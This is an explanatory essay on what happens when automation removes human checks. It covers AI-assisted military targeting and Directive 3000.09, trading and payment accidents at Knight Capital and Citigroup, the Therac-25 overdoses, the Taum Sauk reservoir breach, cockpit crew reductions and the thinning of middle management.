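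Küsters and Conradie reply that there is no evidence that AI targeting has reduced civilian casualties, and that the available evidence suggests the opposite. Part of the disagreement is about the number of strikes. Suppose software halves the share of wrong targets from 10% to 5% but lets an army strike 1,000 targets instead of 100. The number of wrong strikes rises from 10 to 50. Better tools reduce total harm only if commanders spend enough of the time saved checking targets rather than finding more.

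### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and to undergo rigorous checks and realistic tests, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports. The annotated text from CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, shows that a weapon's controls must also make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, a rule that addresses the kind of confusion that led to the F-18's destruction.

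The Arms Control Association points out that the directive does not define "appropriate levels". The directive also does not require a person to approve every shot. A Pentagon official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive's definition of autonomous weapons includes systems that, once activated, select and engage targets without further input while an operator watches and can override them.

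The larger gap is in the steps before firing. The directive governs weapon systems, and it classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets "selected by an operator", no matter how the operator selected them. A missile fired at a building falls into the same class whether analysts studied the building for a week or someone accepted an AI suggestion in 20 seconds. The directive therefore covers the firing step in the table above but largely leaves out finding targets, checking the intelligence and reviewing the legal case. The laws of war and the military's own targeting procedures still apply to those steps.

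A House defence bill would extend the directive to target selection and mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate's version is more detailed, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls its path to final passage uncertain. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further, arguing for treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

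The administration is also revising the rules. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, worried that a rushed revision might limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The Pentagon had already approved a new targeting doctrine in April that gives AI a larger role in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which cites documents seen by Bloomberg. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, an article by the software company SoftwareSeni, interprets the doctrine as moving commanders from approving strikes to vetoing those that AI initiates. That would reverse the default for strikes on the ground, as Patriot did for air defence, but the Pentagon had not released the text when the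 article appeared, so outsiders could not check the interpretation.

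## What happened when trades and payments stopped passing through people?

Before stock exchanges became electronic, an investor who wanted to buy shares usually telephoned a broker. The broker wrote out a ticket, a clerk passed it to the firm's trader on the exchange floor, and the trader looked for someone willing to sell. The broker had a designed veto, because the firm was liable if the client couldn't pay. The clerk and the trader had incidental vetoes. The clerk could ask whether an order for 500,000 shares was meant to be for 5,000, and the trader could call the firm's office before buying if the price seemed unreasonable.

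Before automation, a large bank payment went through a payments office or something similar, where one person entered it and one or two others checked and approved it. Automation removed most of the intermediaries from share trading. Banks still had people approve large payments, but those people approved whatever a screen displayed.

### Trading without a broker in the middle

By 2010 large investors were sending orders to American exchanges electronically, under a broker's identification code but with "little or no substantive intermediation" by the broker. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, describes two arrangements. With direct market access, orders pass through the broker's computers on their way to the exchange, while with sponsored access they bypass them.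 Some brokers offered "naked" access, with no filter, so they might not know what a customer was trading even though the law held them responsible for it. Some simply accepted the customer's assurance that it had suitable controls.

Brokers deliberately removed this check, or at least sold arrangements that left it out. Customers wanted faster trading, lower commissions and more secrecy for their strategies, and a broker who read every order would have made all three harder to provide. The SEC had already seen trading errors "with some regularity", but it worried more about errors at high speed. It calculated that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would send $720 million worth if nobody noticed for two minutes. A clerk writing one ticket a minute would need about a working year to write those 120,000 orders.

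In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. It requires a broker's systems to check orders before they reach the market. The systems must reject an order if it would take the customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size looks wrong, or if it appears to be a duplicate. They must also block orders that would break trading regulations. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself rather than leave them to the customer. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

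The rule ended naked access and restored the broker's veto, but didn't require bringing back the people who used to exercise it.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, had been subject to the rule for about a year when its systems failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, traces the failure to old software called Power Peg.

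Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller orders for the market. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but never deleted it. When Power Peg was in use, a counter stopped it once it had bought or sold everything the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. It wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, a yes-or-no setting on each order. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. Knight didn't require a second technician to review the work, and nobody noticed the mistake. When the market opened on 1 August, flagged orders that reached the eighth server started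 Power Peg, which no longer had a mechanism to stop it.

Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 19,000 trades per order. A floor trader asked to buy 500 shares would have stopped at 500, though nobody would have thought to call that a safeguard. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million on them.

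Knight's staff had several chances to intervene. From 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of employees with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit wasn't linked to the router, and the monitoring screen didn't display it, so anyone watching had to already know it. At that morning's average rate, an automatic stop at $2 million would have tripped in about a second.

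The technology team tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and those servers began running Power Peg too. Knight had given them no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight had checks at earlier stages, which may explain why it believed it complied with Rule 15c3-5. But it had none at the last point before the market, where it could have compared the orders leaving the router with those that had gone in. It also had no firm-wide capital limit that could stop orders automatically. When compliance staff assessed the controls in 2011, they mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that mistakenly said only that Knight had "processes" for complying.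 Eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar mistake, and none of the nine seems to have noticed the error.

The SEC concluded that a "simple double-check" of the new code's installation could have prevented the incident. This is plausible because a second technician would only have had to check that all eight servers had the new code, though one working from the first technician's list might have missed the same server. Comparing incoming and outgoing orders would have caught the fault regardless of its cause. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

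### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order screen had one box for the value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion.

The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, one of the two British regulators that fined Citigroup, follows a trader's order through the firm's systems. The trader checked the total, but a price feed was down and the software had filled the gap with a price of −1. The software therefore showed the order's value as −58,000,000, which looked close enough to the total the trader expected.

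| What happened to the order | Separate stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Limits that the trader could not override cancelled part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected some orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended others after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
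| The rest could still trade when the trader cancelled everything | 42 | $24.6 billion |

By then the system had sold $1.4 billion of shares across European exchanges. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The bank's limits were either hard blocks, which traders could not override, or soft blocks, which they could dismiss. The order set off 711 warnings in a single box that showed only the first 18. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of them were hard blocks. The trader dismissed the other 646 with one click on "Override soft warnings", without scrolling down. Reading all 711 warnings at two seconds a line would have taken about 24 minutes.

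The warning about the order's total size was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing price it showed only that the system couldn't find the total. A last confirmation box then showed the correct remaining figure, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK on that too, so a shorter list might not have prevented the mistake. Traders may have learned to ignore such boxes. In November 2020, someone on the same desk closed a limit warning that turned out to matter, and explained that market data problems often triggered these warnings.

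A hard block on the total would have stopped the order. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, later set at $4 billion, but the bank had never extended it to London. London's main hard block applied to each stock separately and took effect at $2 billion, about 12,000 times the average intended sale of $166,000 per stock.

After that, the slow pace of the sale was the bank's main protection. The trader had chosen an algorithm that spread the sale over the whole day, which left time for someone to object. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave. The desk covering for it had 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not act on them. Its staff were telephoning colleagues and reading newswires to find out why European shares were falling. A third team, whose software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, emailed a warning 20 minutes after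 the trader had cancelled the order.

The trader found the mistake while checking on a different screen whether a junior colleague had booked something correctly, not while following a procedure for catching mistyped orders. The screen showed a large and growing bet against European shares, when the trader had expected the opposite.

Some protection was missing because Citigroup had neglected its controls. In March 2020, when markets were volatile at the start of the pandemic, staff loosened a control so that it suspended trading in a stock after a 15% price move instead of 5%. They did not review the threshold again until after the incident. Citigroup's auditors had also warned in August 2020 that managers of share trading in Europe were not monitoring how often traders overrode soft blocks. Within two weeks of the bad order, the bank set a $4 billion hard block on the total for London,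 cut the limit for each stock to $250 million and returned the price threshold to 5%. The two regulators fined it about £62 million in all.

### Payments that several people approved

In August 2020 Citibank was administering a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. The bank's software could do this only by treating the loan as if Revlon were paying it off, with the principal diverted to an internal account. Three people had to approve the entry. Judge Jesse Furman, who heard the resulting case, found that all three believed they could divert the principal by filling in one field on the screen, when the software required three fields. Citibank sent out about $900 million, and some of the lenders refused to give their share back.

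Furman ruled that those lenders could keep the money. Had that ruling stood, the mistake would have cost Citibank $500 million, according to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022). The appeal court in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) kept the substance of his findings of fact but reversed the result. Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* reports that Citibank settled with all ten lenders that December.

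Each of the three approvers actually examined the entry and thought it was right. But they shared the same misunderstanding, so their checks were not independent, and a fourth approver with the same training would probably have signed too.

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The episode became public the following year. According to the Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a syndicated Financial Times report, a filter for possible sanctions violations had blocked four small payments to an account in Brazil. Staff soon cleared them, but the payments stayed stuck in the system, so the technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee didn't delete and a second person assigned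 to check the transaction missed.

Ninety minutes after the credit went through, a third employee noticed something wrong with the bank's account balances. Like the London trader looking at the risk screen, this employee saw the effect of the entry rather than the entry screen itself. The delay did little harm because the money had only moved between two of Citigroup's own ledgers. Staff could reverse the credit a few hours later, which would be harder to do with $1.4 billion of sales to strangers.

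Citigroup told Lake (2025), in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, that it could not have executed an $81 trillion payment and that other controls would have stopped any money leaving. This is easy to believe, because no bank has that much money. It is less reassuring about smaller mistakes, since the bank did send $900 million by mistake in 2020. The Irish Times also reports that Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024, after 13 the year before.

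### What automation improved

All four accidents began with manual work, whether copying code, typing an order, filling in fields or leaving zeros in a box. Citigroup responded to the $81 trillion credit by promising to eliminate more manual processes. Regulators have also pushed for automation. The Prudential Regulation Authority wrote to banks in August 2020 about the importance of automated controls that prevent bad trades. Three months later, Citigroup's auditors tested 31 controls on the kind of desk that would later place the $444 billion order. Twenty-eight were manual, and the auditors judged only 61% of all 31 effective.

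Automation has also made trading cheaper. The SEC lists lower operating costs, commissions and exchange fees among the benefits of electronic access, and the FCA agrees that automated technology gives investors faster execution and lower costs. Investors receive these savings on ordinary days. When an accident happens, the firm that caused it bears most of the cost, but other investors can lose money too. During Knight's 45-minute accident, its trades helped move the prices of 75 stocks by more than 5%, so some investors paid too much or sold for too little.

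It is unclear whether large errors are rarer now than when clerks wrote tickets. Banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so there are no comprehensive public figures, even for recent years. The famous accidents show that automated errors can grow very fast, but not how often they happen or how many small mistakes software has prevented.

### What a hard limit can't catch

A hard limit is a better check than a person for the errors it covers. It works at 1,000 orders a second, repetition doesn't make it less reliable, and a trader in a hurry can't override it. Citigroup's hard blocks removed more than half of the $444 billion order, even though the trader clicked past the other warnings.

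But somebody has to foresee the error and choose the limit. Suppose the London trader had meant to sell $58 million and typed $580 million in the correct box. The hard blocks that Citigroup added or tightened afterwards would probably not stop this order, because $580 million is far below $4 billion and the average stock order would be under $2 million. The old soft block at $100 million would trigger a warning, but the trader could override it. A colleague who knew what the client had asked for might well notice the mistake.

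Knight's error would have passed limits on individual orders, because each order could look ordinary even though the customers had already received their shares. A limit on total exposure would have stopped the trading without anyone having to understand the fault, which is a good argument for such limits. However, they still allow losses up to the threshold, and once a firm reaches it, they block good orders along with bad ones.

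People also work around limits that block legitimate business. In May 2018, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a Citigroup client wanted to move 3.5 million shares from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell that number at the same closing price. The exchange's computers rejected both orders for exceeding a €20 million limit. The staff who handled rejections saw only the purchase, split it into two smaller orders and got 2 million shares' worth into the closing auction, with no sale to balance it. The price jumped, then fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. When the sanctions filter stopped a $280 payment, staff likewise moved a harmless transaction onto a less familiar and more dangerous route.

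Limits also change after someone has set them. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup traders changed one system's maximum order size about 985 times without the approval that bank policy required, because they didn't know they needed it. Most of the changes were not increases. *Market Access Controls*, from FINRA, the American brokerage industry's own regulator, found that some firms had adjusted a customer's credit or capital limit and never reset it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes firms that had failed to set some of the required limits.

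Removing a limit can be just as easy to miss. In January 2021 Citigroup asked its technicians to switch off some checks in one system because another system already performed them. A software bug switched off the check for duplicate orders too. That May, the system began sending orders for a single stock at about 600 a second and had generated more than a million before staff stopped it. The exchange noticed first; Citigroup's own monitors had received no warning because the check that would have sent one was off.

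Hard limits have therefore replaced the predictable part of the human veto, and often improved on it. Rule 15c3-5 has no equivalent to the clerk's query about an order that was within every limit but made no sense for that customer. A firm could keep some of this check by having one person work out the total from the client's original instruction, without seeing the trader's screen, before the order goes out. This would be too slow for a router sending a thousand orders a second, but it would have been quick enough for a trader selling $58 million of shares over a day.

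## What happened when machines took over checks in cockpits, clinics and plants?

Machines that can hurt people often have an interlock, a switch or circuit that keeps the machine off until conditions are safe, like the one in a microwave oven's door. An interlock is a physical version of a trading system's hard limit, a designed veto that works without a person. In the 1980s a Canadian manufacturer decided that software could do part of this job on a machine for treating cancer.

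### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987, according to the safety researcher Nancy Leveson in *Medical Devices*. No official body ever investigated, so the standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which Leveson and Turner pieced together from public documents.

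The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger than the one for electron treatment through a metal target and a filter, which greatly weakened what reached the patient. A turntable moved the target into the beam for X-rays and out of it for electrons. On the earlier Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented the strong beam from firing without the target in place. AECL, the manufacturer, chose not to copy all of these safeguards onto the Therac-25 and relied on software to make sure the beam and the turntable matched.

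At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the software failed as follows.

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays, which most patients needed, although this patient needed electrons, and filled in the rest of the form.
2. The software began setting up the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator noticed the slip, moved the cursor back, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the form before the eight seconds were up.
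4. The software looked for changes only while it was setting the first magnet, so it missed the correction and left the beam at X-ray strength.
5. A separate part of the software read the corrected form and turned the turntable to the electron position, taking the target away.
6. The screen showed an electron treatment, ready to start. The operator pressed the key, and the strong beam hit the patient directly.

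The machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The screen also indicated that the patient had received only a fraction of the intended dose. Such pauses were routine, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 low-dose faults on some days. One operator recalled learning in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. The Tyler operator pressed the key to continue, and the beam fired again.

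The doctor had prescribed 180 rads, but the patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 and died five months later. He felt the first burst of radiation and tried to get off the table. He could have stopped the second by shouting, but the intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged.

AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, so the clinic started using the machine again. After a second fatal overdose there in April, the operator and the hospital's physicist practised the edit until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. Only someone who typed quickly could trigger it, which helps explain why testing had missed it.

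The Therac-20 is close to a controlled comparison. Its software had the same fault, and students at a Chicago training school had been triggering it unknowingly. Their machine blew fuses, but its independent circuits kept the beam from hurting anyone.

Correcting the code would not have been enough, because the overdose of January 1987 in Yakima, Washington, came from an unrelated fault. The software skipped its check of the turntable's position whenever a counter read zero, and the counter rolled over to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed a button at that moment while the turntable was out of place, the beam fired. Under pressure from American and Canadian regulators, AECL eventually fitted an independent circuit to shut off the beam and a hardware interlock on the turntable. Like a limit on total exposure at Knight Capital, an independent interlock can block the dangerous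 combination whatever caused it.

AECL restored the check on its own machines, but other industries have continued to remove theirs. Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years later, that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. Such a backup may share a fault with the system it is supposed to check.

### Taum Sauk

Taum Sauk, a hydroelectric plant in Missouri, stores energy by pumping water to a mountaintop reservoir and letting it run back down through turbines. Its owner, Ameren, ran it remotely from another plant, under the direction of a dispatcher in St. Louis. Pumps filled the reservoir each night, and nobody was there to see whether it overflowed, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp. moved alarm gauges before dam collapse*.

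*Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (King, Calcagno and colleagues, 2006) presents an investigation for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licensed the plant. In autumn 2004, Ameren had lined the reservoir and replaced all its level instruments. Two sets of instruments were supposed to keep the pumps from overfilling it. Pressure sensors inside a protective pipe controlled when the pumps stopped. If they failed, separate probes near the top of the wall would shut the pumps down when water touched them.

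By October 2005 the pipe had shifted, and the pressure sensors were reading low. Staff noticed and lowered the automatic cut-off by two feet so they would not "pump over the reservoir walls". That would compensate for a sensor that always read two feet low, but not for one that kept moving. The plant's superintendent, Richard Cooper, warned at least ten colleagues by email that the broken gauges could cause an overflow. The Southeast Missourian's *Documents show Ameren's new dam safety chief didn't report problems* reports that a vice-president who received the email later said he and other managers had thought the temporary fixes were enough.

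The backup probes detected contact with water, not pressure, so the fault in the main sensors should not have affected them. But employees had raised them so high that the water never reached them, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *Ameren moved sensors on Taum Sauk reservoir* (2007). On 14 December 2005 the pumps kept running, water poured over the wall and the reservoir burst. More than a billion gallons swept through a state park and injured a family.

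Nobody seems to have decided to run the reservoir without a working check. Ameren ran the plant remotely, employees raised the probes, and managers postponed the repair, and after each step some other protection still seemed to be in place. Caution was unpopular because a fuller reservoir produced more electricity to sell. Cooper told investigators that he had felt pressure from his bosses after lowering the level. A foot of water across the 55-acre basin is about 18 million gallons, so when Cooper lowered the level by two feet, Ameren gave up less than 4% of the volume that later escaped.

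FERC was also a check, but it had last inspected the plant in August 2005. High water and waves at the reservoir on 25 September led Ameren to examine its sensors, but it did not tell FERC because it did not believe the waves were a reportable incident.

An untrained watchman could have seen water running over a wall and telephoned the dispatcher. Ameren's remedies were mostly managerial. It created a dam safety post and planned surprise inspections, but the person it appointed to the post had received Cooper's email in October. Missouri's utility regulator recommended putting one official in charge of safety at all the company's power plants, according to the Southeast Missourian's *PSC*.

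### The third person in the cockpit

Many early jet airliners carried a captain, a copilot and a flight engineer, who looked after the fuel, electrical, hydraulic and air systems from a separate panel. By the late 1960s manufacturers were selling smaller jets that two pilots could fly without a flight engineer. The Air Line Pilots Association, an American union, wanted to keep the third crew member. Union pressure forced United Airlines to fly its Boeing 737s with a crew of three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

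In 1980 the FAA approved a new jet, the DC-9-80, to fly with two pilots, and the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) objected. President Reagan appointed three people to settle the matter in 120 days. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, found that earlier studies mostly supported whoever had produced them, so the three compiled their own figures for American passenger jets.

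| Measure | Two crew members | Three crew members |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures, 1971–80 | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |
| Reported near collisions per million departures, 1975–80 | 15.09 | 25.17 |
| Reported near collisions per million flight hours | 16.02 | 15.19 |

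Passengers and staff hurt by turbulence on Boeing 747s account for most of the large gap in the first row, so it is weak evidence about crews. Which crew size has the lower crew-related rate depends on the unit, because three-person crews flew longer routes. McLucas and colleagues preferred rates per departure because most accidents happen near airports. They concluded that the two records were statistically indistinguishable and that two-person crews were therefore "at least as safe".

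That last step goes a little too far. The rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two people and 51 with three, which is too few to rule out a two-person crew having anything from half to nearly 1.4 times the accident rate of a three-person crew. There was also some evidence for the union's side. Two-person crews filed significantly more voluntary reports of straying from their assigned altitude. When three-person crews spotted another aircraft in time to avoid it, the third member had seen it first in 37% of cases, slightly more than an equal share, although the pilots might have seen it a moment later.

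Later evidence supports the conclusion more strongly than the data available in 1981 could. Two-pilot cockpits became standard on new airliners, and fatal accidents became much rarer. Much of that improvement came from better collision warnings, terrain warnings and training, so the trend can't show that the engineer added nothing. But other improvements outweighed any harm from removing the engineer. Even ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* now describes the two-person crew as "rigorously tested and proven to be safe".

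Removing the flight engineer worked for several reasons. Manufacturers automated much of the engineer's work instead of handing it to the pilots. The DC-9-80 had nine changes that eliminated pilots' tasks, even compared with its predecessor, which also had two pilots. Two qualified people remained, so each could still question the other or take over. The FAA and the manufacturer also tested the aircraft on airline-style routes, simulating breakdowns and a pilot falling ill. The manufacturer conceded that those tests measured physical work better than mental work.

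The dispute probably helped. ALPA listed what the third crew member did besides working the panel, such as looking out for traffic and covering for a sick colleague. Nobody made such a list for the clerk in the payments office. With ALPA's list, McLucas and colleagues could consider each function and suggest other ways to provide it, including collision-avoidance systems, fewer distractions and better teamwork training. They could also draw on 19 million departures by two-person crews before manufacturers extended the two-person cockpit to larger aircraft.

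### From two pilots to one

Removing a pilot from an aircraft designed for two has gone less well. In 1984 the FAA began granting exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets whose certificates required two, a policy it ended in September 2026. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) reports that these jets, when flown by one pilot, have about twice the accident rate of smaller Citations that regulators certified for one pilot with the right equipment.

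The comparison suggests that flying alone is riskier in an aircraft meant for two, but it doesn't measure the value of a second pilot, because both groups had only one. The rate is per aircraft, not per hour flown, and poor training may explain part of the difference. A review that began in 2024 found falsified records and improper tests, and 13 of 14 exemption holders in one class of training provider lost their exemption or were refused an extension. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said that the single-pilot flights had more than twice the accident record of two-pilot ones. He remains open to talks with the industry about another route to single-pilot flying, according to AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026).

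Airliner manufacturers have proposed a more limited change, in which one pilot flies during the cruise while the other sleeps. Rutten, Zon and Roelen studied this proposal for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), using interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments (*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, 2025). They concluded that nobody could currently show that it would be as safe as keeping both pilots at work.

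One reason is that pilots watch each other. In a 1971 study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. A flight attendant looking in every 15 minutes would take seven and a half minutes on average, even if the problem was obvious at a glance. Sensors could monitor a pilot continuously, but Rutten and colleagues found none that could detect every kind of incapacitation. The lone pilot might also fall asleep. In one experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period.

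Pilots also catch each other's mistakes. In one simulated emergency, the lone pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot came back. This is a single anecdote, and a second person made no difference in the student cockpit experiments. But an airline copilot, unlike those students, can take over the aircraft.

These findings do not rule out a better design. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems, so the researchers could not judge how well they would work. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that EASA had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030. In June 2025 EASA said it needed more research and new technology before it could recommend going ahead (AIN, *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research*, 2025). The pilots' federation IFALPA doubts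 that anyone could ever make the risk tolerable. In December 2026 a wider group of transport unions joined the campaign against the manufacturers' proposals (ITF, *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*).

ALPA was too pessimistic about losing the third crew member, which is a reason to treat its current warnings with some caution. But cutting the crew from two to one would remove the person who cross-checks the pilot flying, which the earlier cut did not do.

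### Testing Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* explains in general terms why the person left behind makes a poor safeguard. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skills, which fade without practice, and knowledge of the process, which is harder to recall the less someone uses it. The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to step in without warning has no such time, and is usually dealing with an unusual fault. Bainbridge argued that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

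The Therac-25 case supports the part of her argument about information. The operator could not see the radiation, and the screen showed an underdose when the patient had received a massive overdose. Lost skill was not a cause, since the operator's fluent typing triggered the fault. More practice would not have helped, but an independent reading of the dose might have.

At Taum Sauk the remote operators also had a false reading, but the plant staff knew in October that it was false. They understood the danger and could have stopped the pumps until someone repaired the sensors. Bainbridge's theory is about whether people are able to intervene, so it does not explain why the staff settled for a temporary fix. Pressure to keep the reservoir full is a better explanation.

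Two-pilot airliners show that the problem she described is manageable. Pilots still handle many take-offs and landings themselves, and they practise handling rare failures in simulators, one of the remedies she recommended. Airlines pay for this training even though most pilots will never face most of those failures, but few offices would pay for a clerk to practise refusing payments.

Taking over is harder for a pilot woken in mid-flight, because he has not been following the flight. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, he may have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand what is happening and put on an oxygen mask. Rutten and colleagues found that crews had trouble working together again after an interrupted rest, partly because the sleeper had been out of touch with the flight for so long. Yet in one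 experiment, crews whose resting pilot had been awake for less than three minutes handled an engine fire as well as crews whose rest had not been interrupted. Few crews took part, and the sleeper was already back in the cockpit when the fire started.

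## Did computers thin out middle management, and what checks went with it?

In 1958 Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler forecast in the *Harvard Business Review* that computers would thin out the middle of large companies by the 1980s. In their view, middle managers mostly carried information between the top and the bottom, which a machine could do instead. *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 1993) describes the company such forecasts implied as an hourglass. A few middle managers would move up to more creative jobs, most would move down to routine ones, and executives would bypass the rest. Companies would then also lose many of the people who could question an order on its way down.

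According to the historian Thomas Haigh, consultants, computer makers and corporate "systems men" spent the 1960s promoting a "totally integrated management information system" that would show executives every aspect of their firm. Nobody managed to build one, because the computers of the time weren't capable enough.

### Sixteen studies that disagree

In 1993 Pinsonneault and Kraemer reviewed 16 studies, of which seven pointed to fewer middle managers after computerisation and nine pointed to more. Interviews at 19 insurance companies suggested that computers had removed levels of management. At a shoe manufacturer, computers had cut clerical staff by 17% while the number of managers grew by more than 22%. Pinsonneault and Kraemer thought the studies pointing to an increase were stronger, but few of the 16 had clearly defined "middle manager", so they didn't decide between the two groups.

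They suggested instead that the effect depends on who controls the computers and on who makes the company's other decisions.

| | Top managers control the computers | Middle managers control the computers |
|---|---|---|
| Top managers make most other decisions | Large fall in middle managers | Small rise |
| Middle managers make most other decisions | Small fall | Large rise |

Executives who control the computers have two reasons to cut middle management. It saves money, and middle managers can withhold, bias or alter the information they pass up, which creates uncertainty for the people above them. An executive who buys a system to bypass them is deliberately weakening an incidental veto. Middle managers who control their own computing budgets have an incentive to avoid such cuts, because their pay and status depend on the size of their units.

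Pinsonneault and Kraemer later surveyed 155 American city governments for *Middle Management Downsizing* (1997). Computing was associated with fewer middle managers in cities where authority was centralised and with more where it wasn't. This fits their theory, though a survey can't show whether computers caused the difference.

### Flatter firms, for several reasons

The best-known measurements from large companies came later, in Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf's *The Flattening Firm* (2006), which followed about 300 American firms from 1986 to 1999. The number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from about four to about seven, and the number of levels between the chief executive and division heads fell by more than a quarter.

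The trend fits Leavitt and Whisler's prediction, but it is weak support for their explanation that computers were the cause. The data cover only the top of each company, so they can't show what happened to the supervisors and department heads lower down. Stronger competition is another possible explanation. Guadalupe and Wulf (2010), in *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition*, used trade liberalisation as a natural experiment on large American firms over the same years, and found that competition led the firms to remove positions between the chief executive and the division managers.

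Rajan and Wulf saw the change as delegation, since division heads had gained rank and pay. Wulf later doubted this, and in *The Flattened Firm: Not as Advertised* (2012) she presented evidence that a flatter firm can make more decisions at the top, because a chief executive with no deputy in between can deal with each division directly.

Part of the confusion comes from treating all computers alike. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) separates tools that make it easier to find things out from tools that make it easier to ask someone. Its examples are the nurse, who can now diagnose complaints that once needed a doctor, and the ambassador, who once decided matters of war and peace but now phones home to ask.

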